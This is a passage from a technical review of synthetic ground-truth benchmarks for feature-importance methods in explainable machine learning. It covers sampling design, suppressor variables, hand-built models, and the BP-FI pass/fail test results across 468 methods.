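| Berkelmans-Pries dependence | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Mutual information | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.66 |

All three measures rank the features in the same order, but testing exact values here would mostly check whether a method used the same measure as the suite. Pries and colleagues avoid this by comparing each feature's score with an exact value only on Dataset 11, two of the XOR datasets and the eleven probability datasets.

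### Fixed draws and random draws

Feature-importance methods take rows of data as input, and the usual way to generate these from a probability distribution is to draw each row at random. Pries and colleagues instead include every combination of feature values exactly as often as its probability implies, which they call a fixed draw. Dataset 1 has eight equally likely combinations and 1,000 rows, so each combination appears 125 times. In their random draw for comparison, the counts range from 109 to 136.

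These differences are big enough to spoil an exact test. Suppose the first two features of that random draw became the features of an XOR dataset. The pairs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) would appear 262, 230, 260 and 248 times. This imbalance would give the first feature alone a dependence of 0.044 instead of 0, and the second 0.017. BP-FI would return 0.514 and 0.486. The suite allows an error of 0.01, so BP-FI would fail on its own answer key, even though its results would be correct for those 1,000 rows.

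With fixed draws, the number of rows must divide evenly among the combinations of values. Datasets 6 and 7 have 2,000 rows because three binary features and an unrelated binary Y make 16 combinations, and 1,000 is not divisible by 16. The University of Würzburg's *XAI Evaluation Datasets* use a simpler fixed design, in which every combination of 12 Boolean features appears exactly once, for a total of 4,096 rows.

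A fixed draw gives this precision but has no sampling error, so it cannot be used to test how well a method performs under the sampling error that real data always has.

### Too few rows

Sampling error can distort importances much more than in the XOR example. Pries and colleagues describe a dataset with five features and a target variable Y, all drawn independently and uniformly from the digits 0 to 9. No feature is related to Y, so all five importances should be zero.

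The five features have 100,000 possible combinations. In a random sample of 100 rows, there is about a 95% chance that no combination appears twice. If none does, each combination occurs with only one value of Y, so the features determine Y perfectly within the sample. Y's total dependence on them is then 1, and BP-FI gives each feature about ⅕ because they all play the same role.

Ten times as many rows would barely help. With 1,000 rows, a single irrelevant feature has a dependence of about ⅛, because each digit occurs in only about 100 rows and the values of Y are unevenly distributed among them. Three features together have a dependence of about 0.9, and all five have 0.999. Bringing each feature's score down to 0.01 would take roughly 70 million random rows, whereas a dataset containing every combination of the features and Y exactly once would give scores of exactly zero with one million.

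The same problem affects mutual information when an analyst estimates it from raw counts. An answer key must therefore specify whether its scores describe the process that generated the data or the sampled rows. Here the correct score is zero for the process and ⅕ for the rows. Pries and colleagues accept ⅕ as the desired outcome for a sample this small, but warn that it could lead an analyst to the wrong conclusion. With fixed draws, the rows match the process exactly, so both have the same correct score.

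### Exact values for continuous features

Nobody can list every combination of values that continuous features can take, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use normally distributed features, whose conditional distributions have simple formulas. Some features are independent and others come in pairs with correlation ρ. Y is a sum of terms plus noise, and v(S) is the variance of the best prediction of Y from the features in S.

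Suppose a term g(T) uses a feature T that has mean 0, variance 1 and a proxy. The term's contribution to v(S) is the variance of the best prediction of g(T) from S. The variance of the best prediction of T itself, t, is 1 if S contains T, ρ² if S contains only the proxy, and 0 if S contains neither. If two values of T are drawn independently given the same values of the features in S, then over many repetitions the covariance between the draws is t, and the covariance between g of the first draw and g of the second is the term's contribution to v(S). For normal variables, this second covariance has an exact formula for many choices of g.

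With a correlation of 0.5, the proxy's share of each term is:

| Term | Contribution to v(S) | Proxy alone | Proxy's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | t | 25% | 12.5% |
| T² | 2t² | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| sin(2T) | ½[e^(−4(1−t)) − e^(−4(1+t))] | 4.3% | 2.2% |

The same proxy is nearly six times as useful for the linear term as for the sine. A researcher who guessed the proxy's importance from the correlation alone would get the wrong reference values for the curved terms.

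Some pairs enter Y through their average instead, so both features matter but carry mostly the same information. If the two features have a correlation of 0.9, either one alone explains 95% of the average's variance. Each feature's conditional importance is therefore only 5% of that variance, while its Shapley importance is 50%.

The largest datasets in the study have 50 features and therefore more than a quadrillion subsets, but Yasenov and Adams-Cohen do not need to go through them all. The terms of Y involve separate, independent groups of features, so v(S) is a sum of contributions from each group, and the Shapley values can be calculated one group at a time. No group has more than four features, so each calculation involves at most 16 subsets. They checked the formulas against simulated values for the ten-feature datasets. They also verified that irrelevant features score exactly zero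 and that the Shapley values add up to v(N).

These answers describe the process that generates the data, but each method is applied to a random sample from it. The study draws 200 or 1,000 training rows at a time, with 50 draws for each setting. Because sampling adds error, even a good method will miss the exact values, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measure how large the errors are and how closely the rankings agree, and they set no pass mark.

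### XAI-Bench

*Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) also uses known conditional distributions, but to calculate local importances for a trained model. Its library, *XAI-Bench*, lets users choose the dataset, model, importance method and correlation between features.

The library draws features from a normal distribution, a mixture of normal distributions, or a multinomial distribution, in which the features are counts with a fixed total. It then calculates Y with a linear, piecewise linear, or piecewise constant function, or with a sum of nonlinear terms. Finally, it rescales Y to have mean 0 and variance 1. This makes errors comparable across datasets, because always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 1 on each one.

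To find the worth of a set S of features for one row, the library keeps the row's values for those features, draws the other features from their conditional distribution, and averages the model's outputs. Suppose two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.5, the model's output is X₁², and S contains only X₂, which is 2 in this row. Given this value, X₁ has mean 1 and variance 0.75, so the expected output is 1² + 0.75 = 1.75. A method that treated the features as independent would get 1. On real data, the conditional distribution is unknown, and there may be few or no rows with the required values.

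Repeating this for every subset gives the Shapley values. Liu and colleagues describe the computation as exact, which is true of the conditional distributions, but averages over random draws still contain some simulation error. One row with 11 features requires 2,048 of these averages, one for each subset.

The library then scores a method by the correlation between its output and these Shapley values. This test is much more lenient about scale than the one by Pries and colleagues, because multiplying all of a method's scores by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. It still detects errors in the relative sizes. For a neural network trained on data with correlations of 0.5, SHAP had an average score of 0.81, while SHAPR, a variant that accounts for dependence between features, had 0.93.

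Liu and colleagues also imitate real datasets. For a dataset of wine ratings, they measured the covariances of the 11 real features and generated normally distributed features with the same covariances. They then generated the ratings with a nearest-neighbour model, which bases its predictions on the most similar real wines. The synthetic data has known conditional distributions, but it reproduces only the pairwise relationships among the real features.

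### Recalculating a published specification

An answer key is correct only for the exact formulas that generated the data, and a small misprint in a formula can change the correct answers. The paper by Pries and colleagues defines some datasets in both the main text and an appendix, and the definitions differ in two places.

The XOR formula is Y = X₁(1 − X₂) + X₂(1 − X₁). In the main text, the features are 0 or 1, as XOR requires. In the appendix, they are 1 or 2. The same formula then gives 0 for (1, 1), −1 for (1, 2) and (2, 1), and −4 for (2, 2). This is no longer XOR, because each feature alone now gives some information about Y. For example, Y cannot be −4 if X₁ is 1.

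The probabilities of 0, −1 and −4 are ¼, ½ and ¼. Learning X₁ rules out one of the outer values and raises the probability of the other to ½, so the probabilities shift by a total of ½. Learning Y shifts them by an average of ¼ × 1½ + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 1½ = 1¼. The correct importance in Dataset 15, which contains only X₁, would be ½ ÷ 1¼ = 0.4, not the published 0. Dataset 16 would change from (0.167, 0.167, 0.667) to (0.233, 0.233, 0.533). Datasets 14 and 17 would keep their published values, because the two features still play the same role and determine Y. Someone who checked only the basic XOR dataset would not notice the problem.

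The other difference affects the probability datasets. The appendix adds S to each feature instead of S − 1. When S is 1, Y is still 0 or 1, but when S is 2, Y is now 1 or 2. The value of Y therefore contains information about the selector. For p = 0.1, Y is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.05, 0.5 and 0.45, and the calculation becomes:

- UD(X₁, Y) = 0.05 × 1.9 + 0.05 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.235
- UD(X₂, Y) = 0.45 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.035
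- UD(Y, Y) = 0.05 × 1.9 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.45 × 1.1 = 1.09

The features alone are worth 0.235/1.09 = 0.216 and 1.035/1.09 = 0.950. Averaging over the two orders gives X₁ an importance of ½ × 0.216 + ½ × (1 − 0.950) = 0.133, and X₂ gets 0.867. The published values are 0.1 and 0.9. For any p, the appendix version gives X₁

½ + (p − ½) / (1 + p(1 − p))

which equals p only when p is 0, ½ or 1. The other eight datasets all miss the published values by more than the tolerance of 0.01, with the largest error, 0.041, at p = 0.2 and p = 0.8.

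Both differences are probably misprints in the appendix rather than errors in the experiment. The expected values printed beside the appendix formulas match the main-text definitions. Pries and colleagues also report that the total dependence was 0 or 1 in every dataset they used, which rules out a value of 0.4. They report that BP-FI passed every test, which it could not have done with the shifted probability datasets. The public listing of their code, PyPI's *package to measure the Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance*, covers only the calculation of BP-FI and has no dataset formulas, so it cannot confirm this. Anyone rebuilding the suite should use features of 0 and 1 for XOR and a shift of S − 1 for the probability datasets.

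The paper by Liu and colleagues has similar slips. Its formula for the conditional covariance of normal features has a plus sign where there should be a minus, as the derivation by Yasenov and Adams-Cohen confirms. In the example with a correlation of 0.5, the plus sign would raise the variance of X₁ from 1 to 1.25 once X₂ is known, and the expected output would be 2.25 instead of 1.75. The main text also gives the weights of the linear datasets as 0, 1, 2 and so on, but the appendix gives them as 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 for datasets with five features. If someone generated data with one set of weights and scored it against the other, the most important feature would look irrelevant.

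## Ground truth for the data and ground truth for a trained model

An importance method can describe a trained model correctly and still fail a test, because the model may not have learned what the designer built into the data. *AttributionLab* (2023) gives a minimal example with two classes of one image each. One image shows a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the edge, and the other shows a round object in the centre and another near the edge. Either object is enough to tell the classes apart, so the answer key lists both. A model trained on these images classified both correctly. When the researchers showed it only the edge object, it was always right, but with only the central object it was right half the time, no better than guessing. A method that gives the central object a score of zero therefore describes this model correctly, but the score is wrong according to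 the answer key.

Tabular test suites can have the same problem. On the XOR dataset with a clone, the correct answers in the suite by Pries and colleagues are 1/6 for the clone, 1/6 for the original and 2/3 for the other feature. A decision tree can predict Y perfectly from the original and the other feature without using the clone. The Shapley values for that tree are 0 for the clone and 1/2 for each of the two features it uses, so a method that calculates them exactly gets all three scores wrong.

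A model may also use something the designer did not plan. *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) describes a common assumption behind synthetic tests: a highly accurate model probably relies on the planted feature if that feature is the only difference between the classes. The assumption fails if the generator accidentally creates another difference. Suppose one class of time series contains a bump and the other an oscillation around zero, and the designer then shifts every series to an average of zero. The bump raises the average, so the shift lowers the rest of that series, and a model can recognise the class from the background alone.

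A test has to specify whether its ground truth describes the data or the model. Ground truth for the model can change each time someone trains a new one. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues evaluate explanations of the model, so for them a good explanation has to reveal any spurious correlation the model relies on. An auditor of a bank's credit model would also want this, while a biologist looking for disease genes would want to know about the data.

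Some recent benchmarks still use an answer key for the data to judge explanations of a model. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) trained neural networks on three synthetic tasks with 20 features each, and calculated the correct scores from the formulas that generated the data. Katakam excluded every row that the network misclassified, because the network may have used different features to reach a wrong answer. This helps, but a model can also reach the right answer without using everything in the answer key, as the model in *AttributionLab* did when it classified every example correctly using only half of the inputs in the key.

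On one of Katakam's nonlinear tasks, SHAP gave 41% of the importance to irrelevant features, and Katakam's own method, which filters out directions in which the network's output rarely varies, gave them 24%. The network had fitted all of its training labels, including some that random noise had changed. It may have used the irrelevant features to do so, in which case part of SHAP's 41% correctly described the network.

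### Suppressor variables

The two kinds of answer key also disagree about suppressor variables, which help to predict Y only by cancelling noise in another feature. Suppose Y is the weight of the jam in a jar, X₁ is the weight of the full jar, and X₂ is the weight of the empty jar. The weight of the empty jar is unrelated to the amount of jam. Then

X₁ = Y + X₂, so Y = X₁ − X₂

and a linear model needs weights of 1 and −1 to predict Y exactly. If Y and X₂ are normally distributed with a variance of 1, X₁ alone explains half of the variation in Y, X₂ alone explains none, and the two together explain all of it. The definitions of importance then give:

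| Definition | X₁ (full jar) | X₂ (empty jar) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shapley | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The suppressor becomes more important as the noise grows. If the variance of X₂ is 9, X₁ alone explains only 10% of the variation in Y, and the Shapley importances are 0.55 for X₁ and 0.45 for X₂. SHAP software that treats the features as independent would give X₂ an average absolute score 95% as high as that of X₁, because the model's weights are equal in size and the standard deviations are 3 for X₂ and 3.16 for X₁.

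In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) argue that X₂ should get no importance. They require an important feature to have a statistical association with Y, or to be linked to Y by how the designer built the data. They argue this mainly because people who use explanations often expect them to identify features truly related to the outcome. In medicine, a high score for a suppressor could lead a doctor to believe that a measurement is a sign of disease, or to distrust a model that works well. *Feature salience* (2026) adds that such scores can suggest useless interventions; using a heavier jar, for example, would not increase the amount of jam.

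One objection to the zero score is that the model does use X₂. If an analyst dropped the feature because its score was zero, the unexplained share of the variation in Y would rise from zero to 50%, or to 90% in the noisier case. Supporters of the zero score accept this. Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *EXACT* that suppressors can clearly be useful to a model, but they still consider it misleading to highlight them. The dispute is therefore about what an explanation is for, since a score of zero suits someone who wants to know which measurements indicate the amount of jam, but not someone who wants to know which inputs the model needs.

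Association alone is not enough to decide which features should get a score of zero. Each XOR feature is also unrelated to Y by itself and useful only in combination, yet few people would call it unimportant. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses this kind of case to argue that single-feature scores are not enough, and distinguishes suppressors by their causal role. The weight of the full jar is a common effect, or collider, of the weights of the jam and the empty jar. For a given total, a heavier jar implies less jam, even though the two weights are otherwise unrelated. In the XOR dataset, by contrast, the features determine Y. A designer of synthetic data knows this causal structure, but an analyst with real data often does not.

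To measure how often methods highlight suppressors, Clark and colleagues generated 64 × 64 pixel images containing Tetris-like T and L shapes. They combined four classification tasks with three backgrounds: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels next to a shape reveal the noise underneath it and act as suppressors. The answer key contains only the pixels of the shapes. They trained up to three types of model per task, tuned the strength of the shapes so that average accuracy was at least 80%, and tested 16 importance methods.

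Most methods did worse on smoothed background noise than on independent noise. On smoothed backgrounds, a simple edge-detection filter that did not use the model outperformed nearly all of the methods, both when the shapes could move and rotate and on the XOR task.

These results show that the methods do not reliably locate the shapes, but the methods may still describe the models accurately, because the models probably did use the background. On the linear task, logistic regression reached 89.7% accuracy with independent noise and 100% with smoothed noise, even though the shapes were fainter in the smoothed noise. Comparing pixels with their neighbours would explain the improvement. Clark and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may use only some of the shape pixels, and that an explanation highlighting just those would be equally correct. One of their three measures allows for this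 by counting only the share of importance that falls inside the shapes, but it still penalises any importance given to background pixels that the model uses.

An analyst who wants to describe the data can correct for suppressors. For a linear model, one correction replaces each weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. In the jam example, the output equals Y, so X₁ gets a covariance of 1 and X₂ gets 0. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends this idea to nonlinear models by first approximating the model with a linear one around each row. The resulting method consistently beat the others tested on the Tetris-like images. A test based on the model's behaviour would penalise the same correction for giving no importance to an input that the model needs.

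### Writing the model by hand

One way to know which features a model uses is to write the model instead of training it. In 2021, Riccardo Guidotti proposed synthetic classifiers made of explicit rules. For example, a rule might approve a loan if income is above a threshold and there are no missed payments, so a correct explanation mentions only those two features. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, including Guidotti, point out that these classifiers can test only methods that work from inputs and outputs. Many methods for neural networks also need the network's gradients, which measure how quickly the output changes with each input, and a set of rules has no useful gradients.

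Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, used formulas that are sums of terms, such as

F(x) = x₁ + e^(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

The value of each term is its exact contribution to the output. Most methods return one score per feature, but when a term contains several features, the formula does not determine how to divide the term's value among them. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group features that appear in the same term and compare only the group totals. For example, if a model contains x₁x₂, they check whether the two features' scores add up to the value of that term, after adjusting for differences in how methods define a contribution.

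They generated 2,000 such models and tested five methods on them, including SHAP, SHAPR (the SHAP variant that accounts for dependence between features) and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs around one row. SHAP did best, but all five got worse as the number of features and interactions grew. For additive models trained on real data, they measured each method's average cosine distance from the correct scores, where 0 means the proportions match perfectly. The distance was at most 0.049 for SHAP and ranged from 0.062 to 0.949 for LIME.

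SHAPR did worse than SHAP, which surprised Carmichael and Scheirer. It had done better than SHAP in *XAI-Bench*, where the correct scores accounted for correlations between features. A likely reason on the real datasets is that SHAPR can credit a feature that is absent from a term but correlated with a feature in it, which is correct in *XAI-Bench* but an error in Carmichael and Scheirer's test.

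Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, build small neural networks by hand, so that gradient-based methods can take part. Each network has one type of behaviour, which makes it easier to identify why a method fails. In one network, a binary feature switches the weight of a numerical feature. In another, a binary feature cancels the effect of a numerical one. Lee and colleagues tested six methods, one of them in two versions, on 1,000 rows per dataset and repeated the experiment five times. They also trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error of the scores for some of these tests:

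| Method | Weighted sum | Switched weight | Cancellation | Cancellation, trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.061 |
| Input × gradient | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.108 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 | 0.253 |

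The first three methods use gradients or similar signals inside the network. Integrated gradients, for example, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as a row of zeros, to the actual row. Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values from the network's outputs, so the large gap between them on the cancellation test comes from estimation error rather than different definitions.

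Even when we know the network exactly, we still have to choose a definition of importance. Lee and colleagues calculate most of their correct scores by setting features to zero one after another. Suppose the network multiplies a numerical feature x by 2 when the switch c is 1, and by 1 when c is 0. If x is 3 and c is 1, the output is 6. Their formula sets x to zero first, which lowers the output by 6, and then c, which changes nothing, so the correct scores are 6 for x and 0 for c. Shapley values average over both orders, which gives 4.5 for x and 1.5 for c. A method that computes Shapley values exactly therefore fails this test, although it would pass under Carmichael and Scheirer's approach because its scores add up to 6.

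The cancellation test uses the opposite order. If x would contribute 3 and c cancels it, the formula removes c first and gives 3 to x and −3 to c. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −1.5. The gradient-based methods give both features zero, because the cancellation makes the relevant gradient zero. Their scores are each off by 3 and the Shapley values by 1.5, so exact Shapley values would have a quarter of the squared error. A quarter of the gradient-based methods' 0.175 is 0.044, close to the 0.055 measured for Shapley value sampling. Most of the error in Shapley value sampling may come from dividing credit differently from the formula.

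Zero is not always a neutral replacement either. One test covers features for which zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0. Lee and colleagues write that a good method should give such a feature a nonzero score, but their published formula compares the output before and after setting the feature to zero. If the feature is already zero, the output doesn't change, so its correct score under the formula is zero.

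Hand-built networks make software errors much easier to find. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT should assign them zero importance, but the version in Captum, a popular software library, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum applied in the wrong place, and the error fell to zero when they corrected it. With a trained network, it would have been harder to rule out that the network was using those features.

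However, a method may fail on a hand-built network in ways that it does not on trained ones. On the cancellation test, the errors of DeepLIFT and integrated gradients were about a third as large for trained networks as for the hand-built one. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many neurons, so the gradient vanishes less often. They acknowledge that results on hand-built networks may not represent performance in practice.

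The image tests in *XAI-Units* use trained models instead of hand-built ones, so it is not known which parts of an image the models rely on. Integrated gradients placed 95% of the importance on the planted shape for a convolutional network and 68% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used more of the background, or integrated gradients may have described it less accurately, and there is no way to tell which from the scores.

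### Removing parts of the input

Researchers can also train a model in the usual way and then find out experimentally what it uses. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, created computer-generated images of 50 imaginary bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The correct importance of a part is the drop in the model's score for the species when that part is missing:

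importance of part j = f(complete image) − f(image without part j)

Removing a beak from a photograph would mean covering it with something like a grey patch, and the model might react to the patch instead of the missing beak. Hesse and colleagues avoided this by re-rendering the scene without the beak, so that the real background appears where the beak was. They also removed random parts from half of the training images so that birds with missing parts would not be new to the model. Since such a bird could belong to several species, they trained the model to treat all matching species as equally likely.

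They tested 24 combinations of models and explanation methods. Most methods were fairly good at finding parts that identify the species but bad at ranking them by importance. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the parts highlighted by integrated gradients had an average overlap of 92% with a set of parts sufficient to identify the bird, but the rank correlation between the method's scores and the measured importances was only 0.18. Across all combinations, the rank correlation ranged from −0.52 to 0.58. The order of the methods changed from one model to another, so a test on a single model gives little evidence about which method is best in general.

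The main weakness of this design is that it removes one part at a time, so it has the same problem with correlated features as leave-one-out refitting. If the beak and the tail each identify a species on their own, both can have a correct importance of zero even though the model uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their scores assume a simplified model that processes each part separately, which real models don't necessarily do.

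Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the approach to silhouettes, time series and tabular data. They made the silhouettes by removing the colour from the bird images, and the time series by measuring the distance from the centre of a silhouette to each point along its outline. For the tabular data, they used three features with values of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

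A neural network was trained on about 4 million rows. Only 1,030,301 distinct rows are possible, so changing a feature's value rarely produces a row that was not in the training data.

They measured how much each method's distribution of importance overlapped with the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
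| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |

RISE hides random parts of the input and records how the output changes, and LORE fits a decision tree around one row. The gradient method scores high on tabular data, probably because the researchers "remove" a feature by subtracting 0.01 from it. Such a small step changes the output by almost exactly the gradient divided by 100, so the gradient method and the answer key measure nearly the same thing.

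A larger change can give a very different answer. In a row with x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0.1, lowering x₁ by 0.01 reduces the sum in the formula by 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat there. Lowering x₃ by 0.01 reduces the sum by 0.0019, which makes x₃ about 30 times as important as x₁. But setting x₁ to zero would reduce the sum by 0.5, and setting x₃ to zero would reduce it by only 0.02, which makes x₁ about 25 times as important as x₃. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP all used zero as their baseline in this experiment, so their lower scores do not show that they describe the network badly.

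In the time series, removing a wing changes the length of the outline, which can shift later points to different positions in the series. The measured change in output may then include the effect of moving features that the researchers did not mean to alter.

The ranking of methods also depended on the measure. On the silhouettes, LIME had the lowest overlap with the correct distribution but by far the best result on a second measure, which tests whether relevant pixels score higher than randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute this to LIME's first step, which separates the bird from the background.

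When importance is measured on the model itself, the model does not have to be accurate. The time-series classifier had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of only 0.63. Such a low score would make the test hard to interpret if the correct importance scores described the data, but here they describe whatever the classifier learned.

### Leaving only one useful feature

A designer can instead build the data so that a model has to use the planted feature to be accurate. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows why adding a feature that predicts the label is not enough. The paper re-examines an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images in which the background always matched the animal and the correct explanation was supposed to highlight only the background. A model trained on these images was highly accurate when shown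 only the background, but also when shown only the animal, so there was no firm basis for treating the background as the correct answer.

Their own procedure has these steps:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species.
2. Keep each label with probability r and switch it otherwise. With r = 0.5, the labels become random and the birds no longer predict them.
3. Alter part of each image that now has a positive label, for example by adding a watermark or darkening the centre.
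4. Train a model and keep it only if it is accurate on new images.

If a model doesn't use the alteration, its expected accuracy is at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With random labels and 200 test images, the chance of reaching 95% accuracy by luck is less than one in 10⁴³. The answer key covers every region that an alteration could affect, even in unaltered images, because the absence of a watermark is also informative.

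Zhou and colleagues trained 100 models with random labels, and 70% of them had an accuracy above 95%. In those models, nearly all of the importance should fall inside the altered region. None of the five methods consistently achieved this. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of the importance inside regions that covered 40% of the image. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead a user about why a model made a negative prediction.

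The researchers ran a similar test on 12,000 beer reviews with random labels. They changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model was more than 97% accurate, which it could achieve only by using these words. A model's attention weights determine how much each word contributes to its internal summary of a text, and some analysts treat them as importance scores. Here, "a" and "the" received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of all words.

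The guarantee weakens when the original features still carry information. With r = 0.8, the birds alone allow an accuracy of at most 80%. If the model is perfect and the birds reach that limit, adding the alteration first raises accuracy from 50% (a random guess) to 100%, and adding it after the birds raises accuracy from 80% to 100%. Its Shapley importance is the average of the two gains, 35 percentage points, or 70% of the total improvement. This is only a lower limit, because the model may use the birds less than it could. The design gives a clear answer only when the labels are random and the natural features are useless, which is rare in practice. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers use it before analysing a real model, by training one that must use a known feature and checking whether their chosen method finds it.

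Data with random labels can still contain suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the label by themselves but help a model use other features. For example, the brightness of the surrounding pixels is unrelated to whether someone has darkened the centre of a photograph, but a model can use it to correct for the lighting. Zhou and colleagues state that features outside the altered region cannot contribute to the model's high accuracy, but such pixels could, so some of the importance that the methods placed there may have been correct. A watermark largely avoids this problem, because a model can recognise the text without comparing it with the rest of the image.

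## Turning expected properties into pass/fail tests

A test suite can check general properties as well as exact scores. For example, rearranging a dataset's columns should not change any feature's importance, and a designer can test this without knowing the correct scores. Pries and colleagues proved 16 properties of BP-FI and used 14 of them and one corollary to create 18 pass/fail tests. Proving or disproving every property for 468 methods would have been impractical, so they searched for datasets on which a method's scores violated a property.

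### The rules

The battery works as follows:

- Each method runs once on each dataset, with its default settings and a time limit of one hour.
- A score may miss its required value by up to 0.01.
- A single counterexample on any dataset is enough to fail a test. Tests 13 and 14 are the exceptions. They require a change in some score, and one example of that change is enough to pass.
- Infinite scores and NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0) count as outside the range from 0 to 1, and they make a total wrong in Test 1. But when a test checks whether two scores or totals are equal, two NaNs count as equal.

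The tolerance is the same whatever scale a method uses. On Dataset 3, one random-forest method gave 12.1 to a clone and 11.7 to the original. The difference is forty times the tolerance, but dividing all the scores by 100 would reduce it to 0.004, which would pass. Methods with very small scores have the opposite problem in Test 9, which counts any score between −0.01 and 0.01 as zero. Pries and colleagues justify this by noting that each feature in their datasets is either irrelevant or far from irrelevant, but a method that gives every feature a small score can still fail.

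The NaN rule affected eight methods in Test 2, which compares total importance before and after adding a feature. Three passed only because both totals were NaN, and five failed only because one total was NaN. Two of those five are versions of the ANOVA F score, which divides a feature's variation between classes by its variation within them. Both variations are zero for the constant column in Dataset 7, so the score is 0/0, which probably explains why these two versions failed.

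### The tests and their results

In the table, n is the number of features, and Dep is the Berkelmans-Pries dependence. "Irrelevant" again means null-independent. Where the two counts add up to less than 468, the remaining methods gave no result.

| Form | Test | Requirement | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged output | 2 | Adding a feature with no new information leaves the total unchanged | 92 | 369 |
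| | 3 | Interchangeable features get equal scores | 45 | 421 |
| | 15 | Adding a clone does not raise the original's score | 365 | 58 |
| | 16 | The order of the features does not matter | 172 | 288 |
| Bounds | 4 | No score is below 0 | 438 | 29 |
| | 5 | No score is above 1 | 200 | 267 |
| | 6 | Each score is at least Dep(Y\|X)/n | 97 | 370 |
| | 7 | Each score is at most Dep(Y\|all features) | 132 | 335 |
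| | 11 | No feature scores higher than one that determines Y | 141 | 326 |
| | 12 | Dividing a feature into fewer bins does not raise its score | 241 | 98 |
| Zero importance | 8 | Irrelevant features get zero | 283 | 184 |
| | 9 | Only irrelevant features get zero | 97 | 370 |
| Exact values | 1 | The total equals Dep(Y\|all features) | 1 | 466 |
| | 10 | Dataset 11 gives 1, 0, 0 | 31 | 413 |
| | 17 | XOR gives ½, ½, and ½, ½, 0 with an irrelevant feature added | 13 | 421 |
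| | 18 | All eleven probability datasets give p, 1 − p | 5 | 459 |
| Change required | 13 | Adding a feature raises another feature's score at least once | 243 | 216 |
| | 14 | Adding a feature lowers another feature's score at least once | 314 | 145 |

Tests 2 and 15 both involve clones but have very different pass rates, because Test 15 checks the original feature's score and Test 2 checks the total. If an analyst adds a clone, a method that scores features by correlation gives the original the same score as before, as Test 15 requires. But the clone also gets that score, so the total rises and the method fails Test 2. Across the comparisons in Test 2, 279 methods raised the total at least once and 232 lowered it at least once, so at least 142 did both.

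Test 3 is not neutral, because the Berkelmans-Pries measure determines which features count as interchangeable. In Dataset 1, the test requires equal scores for all three features, so a method that correctly divides the explained variance among them (5%, 19% and 76%) fails.

The lower bound in Test 6 follows from the Shapley formula. A feature comes first in one of every n orderings, where it adds Dep(Y|X), and it never adds less than zero in the others. The upper bound in Test 7 is 0 in Datasets 6, 7 and 15, where the features carry no information about Y, and 1 in the other 25 datasets, where they determine Y completely. At least 68 methods passed Test 5 but failed Test 7, so they gave a positive score to some feature in a dataset where nothing predicts Y.

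Of the two zero tests, Test 8 depends less on the definition of importance. Its irrelevant features have no link to Y, either alone or in combination with the other columns, so most definitions give them zero. Test 9 is more contentious because a method can fail it with scores that are correct under its own definition. Single-feature scores give zero to both XOR features, and conditional importance gives zero to a clone and its original. Raskutti and colleagues distinguish the kind of irrelevance a method is meant to detect from the kind its zero scores identify. Test 9 uses only the scores, so a failure doesn't show whether the method has a different purpose or does its job badly.

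Very few methods passed the exact-value tests. Apart from BP-FI, only one method, a random-forest score, passed Tests 10, 17 and 18.

### Why only BP-FI passed Test 1

A method passes Test 1 only if its scores add up to 1 when the features determine Y and to 0 when the features carry no information about Y.

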